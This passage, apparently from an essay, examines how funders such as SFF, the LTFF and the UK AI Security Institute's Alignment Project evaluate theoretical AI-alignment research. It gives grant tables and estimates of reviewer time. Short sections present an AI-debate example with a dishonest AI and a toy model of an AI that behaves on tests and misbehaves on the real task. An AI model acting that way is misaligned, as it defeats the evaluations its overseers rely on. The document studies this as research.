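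Still, Mowshowitz was sympathetic to theory. He deliberately rated applicants more highly if he thought other funders would find them hard to understand. He continued to support agent foundations research, but less than in 2021 because he now thought that powerful AI might arrive soon. A full-time grantmaker who had to defend every decision to a manager might have found it harder to make these choices.

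*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in the 2026 round, is much more critical. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far longer. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications for interest in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The recommender believed they had read no application in full, and said recommenders often used AI summaries instead. A summary could easily leave out the key part of a theorist's argument, especially if that part is a definition.

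The organiser of the process replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals and divided the deeper investigations among themselves. Thirty hours for 50 proposals would be 36 minutes each, minus any time spent in meetings. The annual round takes five months from deadline to decision, but the speculation granters had approved more than $8 million in two months, so some applicants got money much sooner.

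The critic was fairly mild about the grants themselves, guessing that SFF achieves more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. If so, quick evaluation is neither as easy nor as harmful as the two options in Scott Alexander's challenge to Coefficient imply.

### What SFF gave theorists in 2025

SFF expected to announce its 2026 recommendations that September. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, a Main Track of six people and two smaller tracks that gave extra attention to freedom and to fairness. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, these theoretical groups and individuals received:

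| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
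| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $69,000 | $59,000 | $0 | $128,000 |
| Total | $783,000 | $945,000 | $343,000 | $2,071,000 |

This total is 6% of the round, and $276,000 of it depended on matching donations. SFF describes nearly every grant only as general support, so deciding which recipients to count is partly a matter of judgement. Adding PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, and the Topos Institute, a mathematics group, would raise the share to nearly 10%. The total excludes $1.6 million for MIRI, which had by then shifted most of its effort from theory to policy and public communication.

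Theory received at least 2.5% of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, on a very incomplete count. SFF's 6% is a share of all its grants, including those for biosecurity, journalism and AI policy, so theory's share of its technical AI grants must have been considerably higher. Relative to its size, SFF, whose evaluators spend a few weeks a year on the work, seems to have given more to theory than Open Philanthropy, which has full-time specialists.

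The choice of recommenders probably explains much of this. The Main Track included Nate Soares, who had answered Open Philanthropy's reviewers on MIRI's behalf in 2016, and his colleague Malo Bourgon. The Freedom Track included Mowshowitz. The Fairness Track, whose three recommenders had different interests, gave nothing to anyone in the table. SFF publishes amounts by track, not by recommender, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money depended on Soares.

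Soares had spent years doing agent foundations research and arguing about it, so he didn't need 100 hours to find out what researchers in the field were trying to do. By recruiting him for a few weeks, SFF got the benefit of that experience, along with his prior belief that the research was worth doing.

It also took little evaluator time for the amount of money given away. If each recommender spent 60 hours on the round, twice what SFF suggested the following year, they moved about $48,000 per hour. That is more than double the 2025 average for Open Philanthropy's technical team, even though many of SFF's grants were small. The calculation leaves out the time of the speculation granters, who did the first round of filtering.

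### Nominations and regrants

FAR.AI saves time earlier in the process because its $12 million programme considers only researchers whom experts have nominated. The nominator has usually read some of the person's work, so FAR.AI starts with one informed opinion it didn't have to pay for.

Relying on nominations can be worse for a newcomer with an unusual idea than a hasty review, because a hasty reader might at least notice something interesting. Suppose each nominator who knows a researcher's work has an independent 20% chance of nominating them. A researcher whose work ten nominators know has an 89% chance of at least one nomination. An equally good researcher whose work only one nominator knows has a 20% chance, and one whose work no nominator knows has no chance.

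Nominations don't necessarily disadvantage theory, since a committee of theorists would nominate theorists. But the four grants listed on FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page all fund largely experimental work, such as testing language models automatically and making their safety training harder to undo. Nicholas Tomlin's project on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems, which uses chess and Go as test cases, comes closest to a conceptual question. Four grants are too few to show a pattern, and FAR.AI also planned public calls for proposals.

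Manifund, a charity that runs a public funding website, gives individual "regrantors" a budget to spend at their own discretion. A commenter on Bergal's post counted 16 of them in 2023. Bergal explained that people who wouldn't join the LTFF might agree to be regrantors because they could wait for a project they were excited about and fund it when they had time, whereas LTFF managers had to work through a share of the incoming applications, nominally for at least five hours a week. Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was happy to be a regrantor.

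Regranting could work very well for theory. A theorist with a budget can fund a colleague whose half-finished argument they already understand, without having to explain it to anyone. But no regrantor is responsible for reading applications from strangers. Bergal thought the LTFF might be easier to run as a regranting program, but guessed it would then miss many good grants that came through its open form.

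### Did anyone check the results?

These funders could support theory without a long investigation of their own because they relied on people who had already studied it. Habryka relied on researchers who had studied Turner's work, and SFF relied on Soares. Where nobody had done this, as with the strangers who applied to the LTFF in 2019, a good plan could still go unfunded.

A funder can often reasonably make a small grant, such as $35,000 to a theorist, on a colleague's recommendation. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, a 60-hour review costs $6,000. That is about 17% of an average LTFF grant, so the review would have to improve the grant's expected value by roughly that much to be worth the money. For a $1 million grant, it would only have to improve it by 0.6%. The case for skipping the review therefore weakens as the theorist returns for more funding, and SFF's largest theory grant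 was nearly $600,000.

It is hard to say whether the quick decisions were good, because so few people have gone back to check. Bergal named the theorist Vanessa Kosoy among a handful of LTFF grantees who stood out as "great", but she didn't explain why, and she was judging her own fund. Kosoy's group, CORAL, later received money from SFF, which is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation if SFF consulted the same people as LTFF.

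The nearest thing to an outside assessment is Michael Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023), written for Giving What We Can, which advises donors. Townsend compared the LTFF with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy and found no clear reason to prefer either. His team could spend only about ten working days on each organisation, and he noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does any good. The report assessed the funds as places to donate and didn't examine what individual theorists had produced.

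The LTFF does not appear to have published MIRI's assessments of the three deconfusion researchers. Its decisions also became harder for outsiders to evaluate over time. The fund was short of staff, which forced it to decide quickly, and Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on its grants because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. About 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't disclose.

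A useful check would take fairly little time. Independent experts could spend ten hours on each of 20 old theory grants for a total of 200 hours, about twice what Daniel Dewey alone spent on MIRI. They would also have to read some of the fund's rejected proposals, because a fund that backs only people its friends admire can have an excellent record and still reject the best idea it receives.

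## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses outside expert reviewers, but it has its own alignment researchers too. It is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, has recruited over 100 technical staff. In July 2025 it opened a worldwide call for alignment research, funded by governments, companies and charities. Open Philanthropy's call that year, by contrast, relied on a team of about three.

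The fund started with £15 million and had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million, when the institute announced its first awards in February 2026. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. Open Philanthropy's own figure for technical safety in 2024 was $40 million, so Transformer presumably left out most of the benchmark grants. By either figure, the institute's call for proposals was large for the field.

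### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The percentages for the shortlist and for all applications are upper limits because the total exceeds 800.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800+ | | |
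| Shortlisted | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | 7.5% |

At least 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had the least to read. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and dates, and 200 on the budget, plus a list of the team's five most relevant outputs. According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), after an eligibility check, applications went to Research Sponsors, experts at the institute who judged their quality.

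The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* left one week between the 10 September deadline and the results. Reading 800 forms at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or a full week's work for five people. Sponsors could have started earlier, because applications opened on 30 July. But a theorist with an unfamiliar idea still had to make it clear to a reader in a few minutes, and rejected applicants received no individual feedback.

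Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to work on a full proposal with a Research Sponsor, who commented on the aims, methods, risks and budget. This could help theorists a lot, because a sponsor can point out an unclear step and leave the applicant to rewrite it. Daniel Dewey, by contrast, had to spend part of his 100 hours on MIRI finding out what its position was.

UK AISI gave the sponsors no vote on the full proposals, to avoid "advocacy bias". A separate panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board decided. Each outside funder could also score proposals by its own criteria. UK AISI does not appear to have published the reviewers' names or said how many read each proposal. It names its advisers, including the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, but says their job is to guide the programme's direction.

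The shortlist probably saved thousands of hours of work. If a sponsor spent five hours on each of the 101 full proposals, and three reviewers spent four hours each per proposal, evaluation took 1,917 hours, including the 200 hours of screening. Giving all 800 applicants the same attention would have taken 13,600 hours. On these guesses, the institute and its partners granted about £14,000, or $19,000, per hour of evaluation. Open Philanthropy's technical team averaged about $21,700 per working hour in 2025, so the institute may have obtained several expert opinions on each full proposal without granting money much more slowly.

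The Alignment Project also avoided the trouble Coefficient and the Long-Term Future Fund had recruiting researchers, because its experts could judge proposals for a few weeks and then return to their own work.

### Five criteria

Applicants had to meet all five criteria. UK AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits, but some of the criteria are easier for experimenters to meet.

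| Criterion | What the institute asked for | Where a theorist might struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the programme's aims | Several steps may separate a theorem from a safer AI system |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic timetable | Nobody can schedule a proof |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement | Reviewers may distrust a very unfamiliar idea |
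| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use | The first users may be other theorists |
| Team | Expertise, a track record and a reasonable budget | Newcomers to a small field have little to show |

Actionability looks like the biggest obstacle. UK AISI asked applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators, which a theorist working on idealised agents would struggle to do in detail. But it accepted research papers as deliverables, so a theorist did not have to promise software.

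The grant terms also suit some theorists better than others. The institute pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and it can end a grant or ask for part of the money back if a project can't be completed and there is no good reason. A mathematician could propose milestones such as a literature review, a proof of a special case and a draft paper. A researcher still working out which question to ask would find it harder to propose milestones.

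### Turning alignment into other people's problems

The call began with two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* breaks these down into questions for particular disciplines, arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The theoretical subjects included computational complexity, game theory, economic theory, information theory, cryptography and learning theory. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

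One example is research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Complexity theorists can ask when a judge with limited time will still reach the right answer.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. Each AI states a total for each half of the numbers. The judge can check that an AI's half-totals add up to its overall total, so if the dishonest AI's overall total is wrong, at least one of its half-totals must be wrong too. The AIs then repeat the process on a half they disagree about. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

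A theorist can then ask which other disputes people can narrow down like this, and what happens when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of error at each of the 21 steps, the chance of at least one error would be about 19%. A complexity theorist who has never thought about AI safety can check such results and tell whether they are new. But only someone who knows alignment can judge whether training would produce AIs that argue this well, or whether the disputes that matter split up as neatly as a sum.

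UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes a model that scores well in training but acts unsafely in a different setting. Learning theorists already study when performance on one set of examples carries over to another, so they too can judge much of a proposal on this problem by the standards of their own field.

The institute therefore did some of the hardest evaluation before anyone applied. Its researchers decided which mathematical questions mattered for alignment, so sponsors and reviewers could concentrate on whether a proposal would answer one of them. The institute said it would also consider ideas outside its list, but those applicants had to argue for their relevance themselves, within the same 500 words.

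### AI systems that forget

In one of the funded theoretical projects, Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues want to apply mechanism and information design, the branches of economics that study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. According to UK AISI, they will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and study "memory design", which uses developers' ability to make an AI remember some things and forget others.

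A toy example, which is not theirs, shows why forgetting could be useful. An AI knows that its developer will give it nine tests followed by one identical-looking real task. It gains *G* if it misbehaves on the real task. If it misbehaves on a test, the developer catches it and it loses *L*. An AI that remembers the tests can behave on all nine and then misbehave on the real task, so it comes out ahead whenever *G* is above zero.

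If the AI forgets each task as soon as it finishes, any task it sees has a nine in ten chance of being a test. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if the expected gain, *G*/10, exceeds the expected loss, 9*L*/10, so *G* must be more than nine times *L*. With *n* tests, *G* must be more than *n* times *L*. The tests make misbehaviour much less attractive without changing the AI's goals.

Economic theorists could judge a project like this by whether the proofs are right, whether the results go beyond existing work on forgetful players, and whether they hold under weaker assumptions, such as the AI not knowing how many tests there are. Bergemann and Morris's record is good evidence that they can produce such results. But the results might not apply to real AI systems, because a language model might recognise tests from small details or learn something about them in later training. An expert on mechanism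 design would have no special insight into either possibility.

### How much of the round was theory

The institute has published a list of all 60 awards, but its announcement describes only three. Other institutions have described five of their own, bringing the total to eight. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two projects, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) gives the title of one, and Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, describes two.

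As with Open Philanthropy's grants, a project counts as conceptual only if theoretical or conceptual work is its main activity, according to its title or public description. Projects that combine theory or new statistical methods with experiments count as mixed.

| Project | What the researchers will do | Theoretical? | Who could judge the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Apply the economics of incentives and information to AI | Yes | Economic theorists |
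| Van Roy | Model mathematically how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI | Yes | Learning theorists, in part |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Design human-AI interactions that allow for misalignment | Probably | Economic theorists |
| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Study what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Unclear | Statisticians |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution | Mixed | Physicists and machine learning researchers |
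| Jiang | Develop statistical measures of very rare failures in language models | Mixed | Statisticians |
| Kong | Test a statistical way of correcting bad behaviour during training | No | Statisticians and machine learning researchers |
| LawZero | Build an AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect | No | Machine learning researchers |

Two of the eight projects in the table are clearly theoretical, and a generous reader could count four without including the mixed projects. Those two make up at least about 3% of the whole round. The true share could be far higher, because the table omits 52 projects and the eight are not a random sample. Applying the same rule to the institute's full list would show the true share. Grant sizes also matter, since Kong and Jiang each receive $165,000 for a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, while the programme's grants went up to £1 million.

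Even this small count rules out the strongest version of a claim found on commercial websites, that reviewers would not fund pure theory. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*, for example, advises applicants that reviewers usually want a method, prototype, evaluation or measurable mitigation, and "not just a conceptual argument". But Van Roy promises a mathematical model, and Bergemann and Morris promise a theoretical framework. Theorists may still have had a lower success rate than experimenters. Ruling that out would require the number of theoretical applications as well as the number of awards.

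### Theory with and without reviewers

The kind of theory the institute funded matters a great deal to the claim about staffing. Thousands of academics work in game theory, statistics and complexity theory. They referee each other's papers and broadly agree on what makes a result correct, new and difficult, so a funder can ask a few of them to spend an afternoon reviewing proposals.

Few people can judge attempts to define agency, or to make vague ideas about AI goals precise enough to reason about, and those few often disagree about what would count as progress. None of the eight projects is clearly of this kind. Van Roy's comes closest, because somebody has to decide what "misaligned" means before modelling it, and no academic discipline has an agreed definition. But he is a Stanford professor proposing mathematics, so reviewers had plenty of other evidence for judging his proposal.

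The boundary between the two kinds of theory is blurry. Logic is a well-established field, yet Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one outside reviewer for MIRI's paper on programs that check proofs about their successors.

The eligibility rules may widen the gap, because a lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation. Many independent alignment theorists don't have one, though most complexity theorists do. UK AISI offered to match independent researchers with a host case by case, and said small teams were at no disadvantage. It also warned that people without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win funding.

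The round supports the view that funders with enough expert reviewers will find projects in mathematical theory worth funding. It is weaker evidence that staffing made the difference, because the institute also liked theory more than many funders do. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the call opened, had co-proposed AI debate. On the programme's website, UK AISI's advisers Goldwasser and Lincoln praise the programme for seeking provable guarantees. A funder with as many experts but less enthusiasm for proofs might have chosen quite differently.

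Money seems to have been scarcer than reviewers by the end of the round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its £5.6 million contribution did not influence the selection process but allowed the programme to fund more projects that had already passed expert review. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average was £450,000 per project, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12. At Coefficient, reviewers were scarcer than money. A funder in the institute's position has less reason to reject a theoretical proposal for taking a long time to read, because reviewers have already read it.

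OpenAI also said it wanted to support conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that might not fit a company's plans, and foundational work that would matter if today's methods stopped scaling. This seems to include conceptual research without an established pool of reviewers. But OpenAI left the choice of projects to the existing process, so such research would still have had to pass the first stage.

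### No second round in 2026

The UK government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and said a second round would open that summer. In mid-August, applications were still closed, and UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason. Irving now leads the research organisation Resolution, and his departure may have made another round harder to run. The existing grants also take up expert time. Projects typically have monthly calls with their Research Sponsors, and if each call takes two hours including preparation, 60 projects need 1,440 hours a year. That is three quarters of the time estimated for choosing them in the rough calculation above. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals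 in a later round, but it has not announced a date for one.
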